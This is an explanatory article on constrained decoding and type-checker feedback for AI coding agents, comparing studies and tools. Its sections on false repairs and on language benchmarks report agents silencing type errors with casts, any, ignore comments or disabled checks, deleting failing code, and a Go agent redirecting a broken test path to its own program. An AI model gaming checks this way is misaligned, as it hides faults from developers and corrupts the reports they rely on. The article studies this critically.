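Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, which doesn't compile but would have passed a syntax check alone. With type constraints, it wrote `.toString()`.

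#### Prefix automata and the search through types

The prefix checker is an automaton, a machine that reads the code one character at a time and moves from state to state. A state records the current place in the syntax, the names declared so far with their types, and the type the surrounding code requires. The automaton can be in several states at once. For example, if a program has a number called `x` and a string called `xy`, an expression that starts with `x` could still be either variable after that first character.

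The automaton is a prefix automaton because every state it can reach has some path to a finished, well-typed program. So if at least one state remains after a token, the code can still become valid, and if none remains, the decoding loop rejects the token.

To keep this guarantee, the automaton has to determine whether an expression of one type can still become an expression of another. At `parseInt(num`, it has a number and needs a string. It searches a graph in which the nodes are types and the links are operations, such as reading a member, calling a function or adding a value:

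```text
number  --- .toString --->  () => string  --- call --->  string
```

A number's `toString` member is a function, and calling it returns a string. The search has found a route from number to string, so `.toString` is an acceptable continuation.

The search marks each type it visits so that it doesn't visit it again, but it could still run forever. In TypeScript, every value has a member `valueOf`, a function that returns the value itself. Reading `valueOf` of a function gives a function that returns a function, and so on without end. The search therefore skips types that are more complex than both the starting type and the goal, unless they contain a simple type it hasn't seen yet. The prefix checker is sound but not complete, because skipping types can make the search miss a valid route and reject correct code.

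#### Fewer compile errors, slightly more correct programs

The tests used TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises, and six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. The models wrote functions from descriptions, translated them from Python, and repaired functions that didn't compile. Across the first two tasks, the constraints reduced compile errors by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. Enforcing only the syntax would have reduced them by at most 9% and 5%.

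The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms. The results for writing functions in HumanEval show why, with 159 exercises attempted four times each:

| Model | Programs that failed to compile, of 636 | Programs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103, reduced to 44 | 29.1%, raised to 30.2% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86, reduced to 28 | 41.0%, raised to 43.4% |
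| Qwen2.5 32B | 17, reduced to 2 | 79.6%, raised to 81.8% |

Qwen2.5, the best of the six models, rarely made compile errors, so blocking them could help it only a little. The weaker models made many, but they often got the logic wrong too. On the repair task, where every starting program was broken, correctness rose by 37% on average.

Some corrections were clearly useful. One model called `split()` with no arguments, which works in Python but not in TypeScript, and the constraints made it supply a separator. Another wrote a function that returned a value only from inside a loop. The prefix checker prevented the function from ending without a return after the loop, so the model added a sensible default return value.

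Some corrections still ended in code that didn't compile. When the constraints stopped CodeLlama from using `sort` on a number, which has no such member, the model used `toString` instead and then kept adding operations to the same line until it ran out of tokens. Such loops account for many of the remaining compile errors.

The checks made generation 39% slower on HumanEval and 52% slower on MBPP. The slowdown stays this small because the model's first choice of token is nearly always acceptable (99.4% of the time with Gemma 2 2B). Earlier systems checked the whole vocabulary at every step, and when Mündler and colleagues ran their own prefix checker that way, every exercise hit the five-minute limit.

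#### The origin of the 94% figure

The often-repeated claim that 94% of compile errors in AI-written code are type errors comes from this study, where 94% is the average for the six models on these exercises. The researchers used a separate parser to find the syntax errors, which made up 6%, and counted all other compile errors as failed type checks. The 94% therefore includes undeclared names and missing return statements as well as mismatched types.

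The figure is also a share of compile errors, not of all errors. When Qwen2.5 wrote HumanEval functions, under 3% of its attempts failed to compile and about 20% failed the tests. The exercises are single functions with almost no imports, and the models tested are now old, so the figure is weak evidence of what mistakes a current agent makes in a large project.

### A larger test with the opposite result

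Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, ran the same prefix checker with the same six models and found that it did harm. They generated about 100,000 programs, with ten runs of each exercise at each of three temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and at 0.1 the model nearly always takes the most probable one. These are some of the HumanEval results at 0.1:

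| Model | Passed the tests, unconstrained | Passed the tests, constrained | Compiled, unconstrained | Compiled, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |

Unconstrained decoding passed significantly more tests in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature. The other two showed no significant difference.

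Constraints meant to prevent compile errors raised Qwen2.5's compile error rate from 1.9% to 9.1%. That increase accounts for 7.2 of the 10 points the model lost on the tests. The rest comes from programs that compiled but were wrong or unfinished. About 3.5% of the constrained runs reached the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds, while almost none of the unconstrained runs did. The prefix checker also sometimes crashed.

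#### How rejecting valid code leads to improbable code

The prefix checker doesn't support several ordinary TypeScript features, including forward references, where a program uses a function before defining it. In one exercise, Gemma 2 2B had to count the palindromes up to a given number. Its natural solution called `isPalindrome` in a loop and defined it underneath, which is valid TypeScript. Under constraints, it had already written `is` when the prefix checker ruled out the rest of the name, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests for NaN. Later it defined a helper called `isN` and never used it. The program compiled but gave the wrong answer. In other runs, the same substitution started a loop that lasted until the limit.

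This kind of conflict is common. When Gemma 2 2B wrote code without constraints, 4,231 of its programs compiled, but the prefix checker rejected 982 (23%) of those.

Choosing one token at a time makes the problem worse. In an invented example, a model choosing a name after a dot gives `valueOf` a 40% probability, `toString` 1%, and `toNumber`, which doesn't exist, 59%. If it chose between the two real names in proportion to their probabilities, it would write `toString` about 2% of the time. But the first token `to` has a 60% probability, and the prefix checker allows it because `toString` starts that way. `String` is then the only permitted continuation, so the model writes `toString` 60% of the time. *AdapTrack* (2025) reports a real case in which constraints raised the probability of the function `matrix_power` from 0.20% to 57.70%.

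Biagiola and colleagues measured how unnatural each program was by averaging −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave the token. A higher average means a less probable program. At a temperature of 0.1, the constrained programs were significantly less probable on 22% of the exercises and more probable on only 2%. The programs that hit the time or token limit were the least probable.

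When both methods solved an exercise, their programs were about equally probable. Biagiola and colleagues take this as evidence that the rejected features cause the harm. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the exercises that constrained decoding solves are probably those where the prefix checker rarely intervened. The 982 rejected programs support the explanation more directly.

#### Why the two studies disagree

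The disagreement comes mostly from which programs each study constrained:

| | Mündler and colleagues | Biagiola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written under constraints | Only those that had failed to compile without them | All |
| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval at 1.0, unconstrained | 79.6% | 81.5% |
| The same, constrained | 81.8% | 74.7% |

Mündler and colleagues first let the model write without constraints. If the program compiled, they counted it unchanged in the results for both methods. If it didn't, they generated it again under constraints. The prefix checker therefore couldn't harm programs that already compiled, which were the great majority. The last two rows show that temperature doesn't explain why the studies' results disagree, since they also disagree at the same temperature.

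The researchers used this procedure because the prefix checker covers only part of TypeScript, and they wanted to estimate the effect of one that covers all of it. The estimate is reasonable, because a complete prefix checker would never reject a token in a program that goes on to compile. The two studies' results can both be right, since the first estimates what a complete prefix checker would achieve and the second measures what the existing one does when it is always on. But the first study gave the unconstrained models no second attempt at the programs that failed, so part of its gain may come just from trying again.

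A tool can also use this procedure as it stands. It generates code freely, compiles it, and turns on the constraints only when it retries after a failure. Judging by these two studies, that is much safer than constraining everything.

#### What fine-tuning and a complete checker recover

If the prefix checker can't accept everything the model writes, training can make the model write more code that the checker accepts. Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 when a program satisfied the prefix checker and 0 otherwise, whether or not the program was correct. For Qwen2.5 on HumanEval, the constrained score rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, which closed about half of the gap between the constrained and unconstrained scores. Gemma 2 2B closed its gap on HumanEval, but only because its unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%.

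Even these gains may be larger than those on new code, because the final test used the whole benchmark, including the exercises used for training. Those were the exercises in each benchmark that most often conflicted with the prefix checker.

The other remedy is a complete prefix checker. Since none exists for TypeScript's types, the researchers switched to TOML, a simple format for configuration files, and enforced only its syntax. They then removed small parts of the grammar to see how much the models depended on them. The table gives the share of 100 tasks, averaged over ten runs, in which the output exactly matched the reference:

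| Rule during generation | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Full TOML grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before an equals sign | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The full grammar helped the smallest model greatly and the largest not at all, because the largest made almost no syntax errors.

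The last row is more surprising. When a single optional space was forbidden, the strongest model ran out of time or tokens in 97% of its runs. Forbidding comments made no difference, probably because a short configuration file seldom needs one, whereas models write `name = value` with spaces on almost every line. The harm depends more on how often the model would have used the excluded part of the language than on how much of the language the rule excludes.

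### Newer systems

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes prefix checkers easier to write by letting the developer state rules about syntax trees, as an ordinary type checker does, instead of about strings of characters. The system computes a compact description of every syntax tree that the code so far could become, removes the trees that break a rule, and tests whether any are left.

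The paper's introductory example is a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After `1+2`, the system rejects a plus sign, which would leave the even number 2 in the sum. It accepts another digit because the output could still become `1+221`, a valid answer. The same method enforces types for a subset of TypeScript, where it produced well-typed programs more often than unconstrained decoding or checking syntax alone.

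Language coverage is still narrow. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) uses a small typed variant of Lua.

Other systems check less, which makes complete coverage easier. *PackMonitor* (2026) restricts the names of software packages to a list of valid ones. Miranda-Pena and colleagues used a grammar of real Python library features. It reduced invented features on one of their three benchmarks and had mixed effects on the other two. The average response time rose from 22 to 35 seconds. In one example, the model had invented the parameter `use_line_collection` for a plotting function, but with the grammar, it used real ones.

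#### Checking unfinished code with the real compiler

Four of the six researchers who developed type-constrained decoding have since tried a different approach. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) also checks code while the model writes it, but uses the real compiler and returns its error message to the model. The system is for Rust, a language with strict rules about memory.

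The main idea is to close the unfinished program so that the compiler can read it. Translated to the shop, the model might have written this much of `lineTotal`:

```ts
export function lineTotal(text: string, quantity: number): number {
  const unit: number = parsePrice(text);
  return unit *
```

The tool replaces the unfinished expression with a placeholder that fits any type, and adds the missing bracket:

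```ts
export function lineTotal(text: string, quantity: number): number {
  const unit: number = parsePrice(text);
  return hole();
}
```

The function `hole` works like the `_()` used earlier to find an expected type. The compiler now reports the `null` error at call 1. The tool stops the model, adds the partial code and the error to the prompt, and restarts generation. The model continues writing while a check runs, and the next check uses the latest code.

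The model can then change something it has already written, which constrained decoding doesn't allow. In the paper's Rust example, a function stores a reference to part of a message in `tag`, removes that part from the message, and then uses `tag`. Rust forbids this, and the fix is to store a copy on the first line instead. By the time constrained decoding can detect the conflict, that line can no longer be changed. It can only block the dot after `tag`, which forces the model to extend `tag` into some other name. With generative compilation, the model gets an explanation of the conflict and can rewrite the first line.

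The design also reverses the priorities of type-constrained decoding. Its main requirement is never to reject code that could still become valid. If it misses an error, a later check or the final compilation will catch it. The researchers give a computer-checked proof of this property for a small model of Rust and informal arguments for the full language. In the full language, the tool has to ignore certain errors until the program is finished, such as a call to a function that the language model hasn't defined yet, which is the feature that caused the `isPalindrome` failure.

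Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models on translating C projects to Rust and on writing code for recently changed libraries. In most combinations of model and task, the method led to fewer compile errors and more correct programs than waiting to check the finished file.

### Why this hasn't reached whole repositories

The prefix checkers for types cover too little of any real language. The one for TypeScript doesn't support general imports, user-defined classes or types, enums, or forward references. Three of the shop's five source files begin with an import, so the checker can't handle even this tiny project. Biagiola and colleagues give the same reason for not testing on SWE-bench. Extending the coverage means rebuilding much of a compiler so that it can check unfinished code. The TypeScript prefix checker has about 11,000 lines, while the official compiler has over 427,000.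 Monitor-guided decoding works across a repository because it uses an existing language server, but it prevents only the errors for which someone has written a monitor.

Access to the model is the other obstacle. The decoding loop needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and companies that sell access to closed models generally return only the chosen text. A developer can therefore use constrained decoding with an open model but not with most of the models behind popular coding agents. The companies could build type constraints into their systems, as they did for JSON, but they would need a prefix checker for each language. Generative compilation avoids this obstacle because it exchanges only text with the model.

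Blocking ill-typed code also helps less as models improve, at least in common languages. Mündler and colleagues argue that strict or rare languages are a better target, and cite compile error rates of 18% to 39% in Rust and 40% to 60% in OCaml and Haskell. Those rates come from models of 2024 and early 2025, and current models probably do better.

Even a complete prefix checker with full access to the model would have trouble with a change like the one to `parsePrice`. When the model writes the new return type `number | null`, four calls in other files stop compiling, and nothing it could add to `price.ts` would fix them without undoing the change. A strict rule against type errors anywhere in the project would therefore block the edit. A change across several files usually has to introduce temporary errors, which the agent fixes after the edit.

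## Returning type errors to the agent after an edit

When an edit breaks other code, the agent can run the type checker, read the errors and repair them. This needs only a command and its text output, so it works with any model. But an agent can waste time on errors unrelated to its task, or remove an error message without fixing the fault. Study results differ on whether this loop helps agents finish more tasks.

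### The loop on `parsePrice`

Suppose the agent has just given `parsePrice` its new return type. It runs `tsc --noEmit`, which uses the TypeScript compiler purely as a checker, and gets four errors. Without the extra lines of explanation that come with some of them, they are:

```text
src/budget.ts(4,3): error TS2322: Type 'number | null' is not assignable to type 'number'.
src/cart.ts(5,9): error TS2322: Type 'number | null' is not assignable to type 'number'.
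src/cart.ts(9,17): error TS2345: Argument of type 'number | null' is not assignable to parameter of type 'number'.
src/invoice.ts(4,10): error TS2531: Object is possibly 'null'.
```

Each line gives a file, a position, an error code and a message. The agent opens `cart.ts`, makes `lineTotal` throw an error when the price is `null`, and runs the command again. Three errors remain, and it works through them the same way.

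A repair doesn't always reduce the number of errors. If the agent lets `readLimit` also return `null`, the error in `budget.ts` disappears, but new ones appear wherever the shop's code calculates with the limit. An agent that judged repairs by the error count would undo this one, even though it may be the right choice.

Kiro's *Are AI coding agents actually getting better?* shows the loop on a real TypeScript file. The check found a number where the code needed a string, an assignment to a read-only property, and a property called `itemAge` that the model had made up. The agent edited the file, checked again and got no errors.

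The shop code declares its types, so every error is on a line that needs an edit. Errors are harder to locate in languages that infer most types. For *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) made 60 faulty versions of short programs, each with one type error. The programs are in Shplait, a teaching language in which functions need no type annotations. Its checker detects a mistake only when two inferred types conflict, which can happen far from the mistake. It reported the right line for 39 of the 60 programs and was off by 1 to 44 lines for the others.

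### Temporary errors

The four errors above don't mean that the edit was wrong, only that the change isn't finished.

Some temporary errors need no repair. Suppose the agent starts in `cart.ts` and imports a function from `messages.ts`, which it plans to write next. A check at this point reports that the module doesn't exist. The agent should go on to write the file, but if it tries to fix every error immediately, it may delete the import.

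Import errors are also the most common kind in Kiro's data, making up about a third of all reported errors for most models and over half for one. Some are real mistakes, but the same message appears when the package isn't installed yet.

Errors are easier to interpret next to the edits that caused them. *Raw Pointer Rewriting with LLMs for Translating C to Safer Rust* (2025) describes a system that gives the model each compile error together with the statements it has just changed, because those are the most likely cause. In the shop's code, the errors are on lines the agent hasn't touched, but seeing the new return type beside "Object is possibly 'null'" would still show the agent why a line that used to work no longer does.

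### When to check and what to report

#### After each edit or at the end

*Type Checking in Agentic Workflows* (2026), from the team behind Meta's Python type checker Pyrefly, reports that checking after every edit worked best in the team's tests. When the check ran only once, at the end of the task, the models never went back to fix anything. They also responded better when the errors arrived as a separate message than when they were attached to the edit confirmation. Reporting zero errors was useful too, because without that report the models tended to keep searching the code to verify their own work.

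Agents that decide for themselves whether to check do so much less often. Kiro analysed about 1.5 million conversations that Amazon employees had with Claude models between January and June 2026. Depending on the model, the agent used the diagnostics tool in 3% to 22% of coding conversations. Newer models didn't consistently check more. Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, about twice that of its two successors. *Type errors cost our coding agents under 1% of their time* (Nazarova, 2026) reports that agents ran `tsc` in only one in ten TypeScript runs.

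*Type Errors for Better Agent-Assisted Development*, by the Meta engineer Into (2026), compares two ways to get code type-checked while an agent works on it. A skill is a file of instructions on when and how to run the checker, but agents don't use skills consistently. A hook is stricter because the agent's software runs the check automatically at a set event, such as when the agent tries to stop.

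A hook can also stop the agent from finishing while errors remain. Kiro cites experiments in which this cut the acceptance of incorrect code from about 90% to 8%. The effect must depend heavily on the task, since a type checker can block only the faults it detects. Still, the result suggests why a check at the end failed in Pyrefly's experiment but may work as a hook, which the agent can't ignore. For a change like the one to `parsePrice`, the software could report errors after every edit but require the agent to fix them only before it finishes.

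#### One file or the whole project

Checking only `price.ts` would find no errors, because all four are in other files. Language servers can miss these errors because they often report errors only for files the agent has opened.

Models seem to be slowly checking more files at a time. In Kiro's data, Sonnet 4 averaged 1.57 files per check, and the newest models average about 1.9. That is enough for a file and its test, but it would cover only some of the shop's callers. Where checking the whole project takes seconds, as it now does even in large TypeScript projects, there is little reason to check less.

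#### All errors or only new ones

Many projects already have type errors, and returning all of them to the agent can do harm. In Pyrefly's experiment, models working on code with few type annotations fixed imports and signatures in neighbouring code instead of doing their task. Claude models tried to fix every error they saw, so irrelevant errors often distracted them from the task. GPT models stayed on task but also ignored relevant errors unless the software made them respond.

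One solution is to silence the old errors first, as the command `pyrefly suppress` does, so that the agent sees only errors that appear later. The agent's software could instead save a list of errors before the task and report only errors that aren't on the list. It would have to match them by file, error code and message, because edits shift the line numbers.

Reporting only the errors in edited files can miss new errors in other files. In the shop, all four errors are new, and none is in the file the agent edited.

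#### Command or language server

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, leaves language servers off by default. Its documentation page *LSP Servers* explains that they can get out of sync with the files, use a lot of memory, behave differently across versions and projects, and slow the agent down. The page recommends having the agent run the project's own lint and type-check commands and listing these in a file such as AGENTS.md.

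OpenCode used to start a language server whenever the agent opened a file in a supported language. Version 2 currently doesn't use language servers when it reads or edits files. Into also prefers the command line, even though Pyrefly includes a language server, because the protocol uses more tokens and makes it harder to keep diagnostics in sync with edits.

A command has drawbacks too. It may have to analyse the whole project again each time, and it runs only if the agent calls it. Two companies have changed their tools to avoid these problems.

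### Two tools adapted for agents

#### CircleCI's configuration checker

CircleCI builds and tests each customer's software according to a configuration file that the customer writes. Models are less reliable with this format than with that of its rival, GitHub Actions. They write files that look right but contain errors such as a misspelled parameter, which the agent discovers only when the build fails minutes later.

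CircleCI already had a command that sends the file to its real compiler, but the command needs a network connection and its messages don't give positions in the file. CircleCI instead updated its language server, which adds diagnostics to Claude Code's context after every edit (Steyert-Woods, 2026, *AI agents know the popular DSLs. Here's how to teach them yours*).

The first task was to make the diagnostics correct. Steyert-Woods ran the server on 599 configuration files that already worked in production, and it reported 770 errors. A single bug caused 484 of them. The server looked for certain shared packages in the wrong place, reported them as missing, and flagged everything that depended on them. Steyert-Woods considers a wrong diagnostic worse than none, because the agent will change working code to clear it.

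The team therefore decided that the server must never report an error in a file the compiler accepts. In generative compilation, too, a false error matters more than a missed one. Claude did most of the work over about a month, checking the server against the compiler's source code, nearly 700 of the compiler's test files, and the company's own configurations.

The team also had to make the server handle unfinished code, because an agent often leaves a file incomplete between edits. Tests that entered each file one token at a time and cut lines off in the middle found five crashes. Another bug placed every syntax error one line too low.

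Afterwards, Claude took a few thousand lines of TypeScript that generated a configuration and replaced them with a plain configuration file in one pass. The result worked on its first run. This is encouraging, but it is one task, and nobody tried the same task without the improved server.

#### Tricorder's warm compiler session

A fresh Haskell build after each edit can be slow, so Tricorder, a tool from the company Tweag, keeps the compiler's interactive session running in the background. The session recompiles only what an edit affects, and the build has often finished by the time the agent asks for the current errors and test results.

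As a result, an agent that omits `--wait` may receive the errors from before its last edit. Bakke (2026), in *Tricorder MCP server*, reports that agents made such mistakes in long sessions. They had read the command's instructions once, at the start, and the details got lost as the context filled up. Tweag therefore turned the commands into MCP tools, whose descriptions the agent's software sends to the model on every turn.

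On a command line, a type checker normally signals failure both when it finds errors in the code and when it can't start. Tricorder's tools return errors in the code as a normal result, so the agent can recognize when the tool itself has failed. Bakke demonstrates the tools on one small task but doesn't measure how much time they save.

### False repairs

An agent can remove a type error without fixing the fault. Here are four ways to do so at call 1:

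```ts
const unit: number = parsePrice(text)!;           // claims the result isn't null
const unit: number = parsePrice(text) as number;  // claims the result is a number
const unit: any = parsePrice(text);               // turns off checking for unit
// @ts-ignore
const unit: number = parsePrice(text);            // hides the error on this line
```

All four pass the checker and compile to the same JavaScript statement as the original line. JavaScript treats `null` as zero in a multiplication, so the customer pays nothing for the goods. The same `!` at call 3 would crash the page.

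Agents can also delete the code that contains the error or replace it with an empty function, as some did in Bun's move to Rust. Turning off `strictNullChecks` would remove all four of the shop's errors at once. *AI has a clear vendetta against PyRight* reports that every agent the developer had tried often switched off the failing check. The developer's prompt therefore forbade new ignore comments and changes to the checker's settings, and allowed the agent to skip errors it couldn't fix.

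#### How common they are

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) provides the best available count. It compares 545 pull requests (proposed changes) by coding agents with 269 by people, all involving types in TypeScript projects. On average, agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request, while people added it 0.24 times. Agents also used more type assertions, such as `as number`, and more non-null assertions, the `!` in the example.

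The ninefold difference probably exaggerates how differently a typical agent behaves. The standardized effect size is only 0.32, which implies a standard deviation of about six per pull request, so a few pull requests with many uses of `any` must account for much of the average. The agents also used about twice as many different type features of every kind, so they may have written more typed code. GitHub Copilot removed `any` more often than it added it, while Cursor added it about two and a half times as often as it removed it.

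These 2025 pull requests show only the finished code. An agent may have written `any` from the start, without having seen an error, so the share of type errors that end in a false repair is unknown.

Lee and colleagues worry that reviewers let such code through, because projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and only 25.3% of those written by people. But most of the people's pull requests had no decision yet, since projects had rejected only 2.6% of them, compared with 42.6% of the agents'. Among pull requests with a decision, projects accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the people's.

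#### When silencing an error is right

Some errors are false positives, and an ignore comment is then reasonable. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) uses one agent to investigate whether a warning in Java code is real. A second agent may suppress the warning only if the first has judged it false, and it is instructed to suppress it only on a single line. Suppressing a rule for a whole class could hide real warnings in code added later.

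Tests catch many false repairs, but only in code that they run. In an early version of their experiment, Krishnamurthi and Flatt got absurd results because some of the errors were in code the tests never reached. If the checker expected a number there, the model could write 42 and pass. They then made sure that every error caused at least five tests to fail, and 97.9% of the repairs that satisfied the type checker also passed all the tests. The programs had nothing else wrong, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary work.

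### Whether types help agents finish more tasks

Many developers expect AI to favour typed languages. Nazarova quotes GitHub's argument that type systems "reduce ambiguity and catch LLM errors before production". She also quotes Simon Willison, co-creator of Django, who is coming round to type hints. A type checker can flag a misspelled method within seconds, even if no test runs that line. Into makes the same case for missed call sites. If an agent reports that it has updated 47 calls, few people will check them all, let alone search for any it missed.

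Types may also help an agent read code. The developer Ronacher points out that languages with a lot of type inference leave the types out of the text, so an agent needs a compiler or language server to find out an expression's type. Fully dynamic languages are worse in this respect.

Nazarova notes that the often-repeated figure, that 94% of compile errors are type errors, doesn't measure whether agents finish more tasks when they receive type errors after an edit.

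#### Comparing languages

Evil Martians, the software consultancy where Nazarova works, compared public benchmark results for real issues in ten languages. On tasks of equal difficulty, agents solved about 65% in both typed and dynamic languages, and 67% in Python. After the team corrected the benchmarks' language labels, agents did no better in TypeScript than in plain JavaScript on any of three benchmarks.

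Endoh, one of the core developers of Ruby, ran a more controlled test in March 2026. Endoh, in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write a small version of the version control program Git and then extend it. There were 15 language setups with 20 trials of the two phases, or 600 runs. These are some of the averages for both phases together:

| Setup | Time | Cost |
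|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 73 s | $0.36 |
| Ruby with the type checker Steep | 187 s | $0.84 |
| Python | 75 s | $0.38 |
| Python with the type checker mypy | 125 s | $0.57 |
| JavaScript | 81 s | $0.39 |
| TypeScript | 133 s | $0.62 |
| Go | 102 s | $0.50 |
| Rust | 114 s | $0.54 |
| Perl | 130 s | $0.55 |
| Lua | 144 s | $0.58 |

Endoh concludes that static typing made the work 1.4 to 2.6 times slower and more expensive. But Perl and Lua, which are dynamically typed, took about as long as TypeScript. Ruby, Python and JavaScript may have been fast partly because models are trained on so much code in those languages. Comparisons of the same language with and without type checking are better evidence, and they show that writing and checking type annotations takes time. Since all but three of the 600 runs passed, the test can't show whether types make success more likely. Endoh acknowledges a bias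 towards Ruby and agrees that types may be worthwhile in larger projects.

*What's the best programming language for coding agents?* finds serious faults in this experiment. One test tried to run a program at a path that didn't exist. A Go agent got around this by creating a link there to its own program, so the test ran the Go program for every later language. The two failures in Rust came from the missing path, and Rust gets a perfect score when the test runs the right program. Two other tests pass regardless of the value they are meant to check. The agents could also see all the tests, and many left out large parts of the specification.

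The same essay describes two larger experiments with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, agents wrote a decoder for the compression format Zstandard from its specification, without seeing the tests. At medium effort, the common dynamic languages did best. At the highest effort setting, results were mixed, with a couple of static languages at the top. In the other experiment, agents wrote a version of the document converter Pandoc, and typing had no strong relationship to either cost or success. Popular languages tended to do better in both experiments.

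An agent's familiarity with the language also seems to affect the repair loop. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) analysed 2,000 agent runs on programming problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. Success rates were similar, but agents used the fewest output tokens in Python and the most in OCaml. One reason is that in unfamiliar languages, agents repeatedly wrote code that didn't compile.

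Comparisons like these can't isolate the effect of types, because languages also differ in their training data, libraries and typical projects. Benchmarks built from real issues could also miss even a large benefit from types. In a typed project, the checker catches many mistakes before anyone can report them, so the issues that remain are mostly ones that types couldn't prevent.

Error counts are also a poor way to compare languages. In Kiro's data for Opus 4.6, 26.7% of Java files had at least one error, compared with 15.1% of Rust files, 8.6% of TypeScript files and 1.6% of JavaScript files. Kiro attributes the low JavaScript rate to how little JavaScript's tools check.

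#### The same code with and without a checker

It is more informative to keep the code the same and change only the feedback. Krishnamurthi and Flatt gave a model their 60 faulty programs with four kinds of feedback, ten times each. These are the shares of attempts that ended in a correct program:

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
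| Failed tests only | 33.5% | 92.8% | 62.8% |
| The two conflicting types, usually without a location | 41.7% | 93.3% | 54.0% |
| The types and the location of the conflict | 47.8% | 94.2% | 65.8% |
| The types and all the expressions involved | 52.8% | 95.7% | 69.7% |

The full type error helped the small model, Qwen, a great deal. It helped Haiku by only 3 points, because Haiku could already repair most of the programs from the failed tests. When the researchers replaced every name in the programs with two random letters, the task became harder and the full error helped Haiku by 7 points. On the original programs, Haiku also used 40% fewer input tokens with full type errors than with tests alone.

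More detail didn't always help. One program was missing a call to the function that measures the height of a tree. Qwen repaired it in nine of ten runs when given little more than the conflicting types, but in only one when also given the location of the conflict.

Successful repairs usually took a single edit, so the error message seems to help the model guess right the first time. However, the experiment favours type checkers because the only fault in each program was a type error. It shows that reporting type errors helps a model repair faults that a type checker can detect, but it doesn't measure how much of an agent's work involves such faults.

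Generative compilation showed a similar benefit in Rust. *PhantomRun* (2026), a study of software for embedded devices, found that most compile errors could be fixed by changing one or two lines.

Two other experiments used more ordinary tasks. In Pyrefly's experiment, giving type errors to agents working on Meta's well-typed internal code raised their success rate from about 80% to 84%, and they generally finished faster. On SWE-bench Verified, where the projects have few type annotations, the errors made no meaningful difference. The Pyrefly team concludes that type checking helps only in well-typed code. That is plausible, but the two tests also used different models and type checkers, which could explain the different results. It would also take several hundred tasks to distinguish a 4-point gain from chance.

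In the other experiment, Nazarova had agents work on one Ruby on Rails web app in plain Ruby and with types added using either Sorbet or RBS. Over 104 runs, the agents solved 57% to 61% of the tasks with types and 58% without. The agents with types ran the checkers when told to, which took 20% to 28% of their time.

With 104 runs in three setups, or about 35 each if divided evenly, even a real gain of 15 points would usually have gone undetected. The result is therefore stronger evidence that type checking took time than that it had no benefit. The runs covered a single app in a language that wasn't designed for static types, so the result may not apply to a TypeScript project that has had types from the start.

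In a separate set of 24 runs on Rails and Rust, type errors took up less than 1% of the agents' time. One agent spent 13 minutes on one check in a web browser, which was longer than agents spent on all the Ruby type errors in twelve Rails runs. This suggests that preventing type errors would save these agents little time, but the measurement covers only the errors they dealt with, not any that went unnoticed.

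Both sides have commercial interests in the answer. The Rails Foundation announced in *Agents on Rails* (2026) that it had commissioned Evil Martians to test coding agents on Rails, so the firm has a stake in Ruby. Meta makes Pyrefly, and GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which makes TypeScript.

These experiments also measure success by tests, so they can understate the benefit of a type checker. If the shop had no test with an unreadable price, an agent that changed `parsePrice` but not call 3 would pass every test. A type checker would report that call, but using one would not change the agent's benchmark score.

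## Checking more than types: custom rules and proofs

The type checker accepts `parsePrice(text) ?? 0`, although it gives the goods away whenever a price is unreadable. A team that wants to rule this out has to write its own check. These are the main options, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Check | A property of `parsePrice` it can enforce | What the team writes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower type | No ordinary number can stand in for a price | One line, plus new annotations |
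| Custom rule | No caller replaces an unreadable price with a default | About six lines |
| Type with a condition | A price is never negative | One line, plus hints for the verifier |
| Full proof | Parsing a printed price gives the same amount back | Two lines to state, many more to prove |

### One property at each level

#### A narrower type

A team can define a type for prices that excludes both `null` and ordinary numbers:

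```ts
export type Price = number & { readonly brand: "Price" };

export function parsePrice(text: string): Price | null {
  const value = parseFloat(text.replace("$", ""));
  return Number.isNaN(value) ? null : (value as Price);
}

// src/cart.ts
const unit: Price = parsePrice(text) ?? 0;  // error: 0 isn't a Price
```

When the program runs, a `Price` is just a number. The brand exists only for the type checker, and only `parsePrice` should add it. The protection works only where the code requires a `Price`, so if `lineTotal` still declares `unit` as a `number`, the faulty line passes as before. A model can also bypass `parsePrice` by writing `0 as Price`.

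#### A custom rule

A custom analysis rule bans a pattern in the code. This one is for ast-grep:

```yaml
id: no-default-price
language: TypeScript
severity: error
message: Handle the unreadable price instead of using a default.
rule:
  pattern: parsePrice($TEXT) ?? $DEFAULT
```

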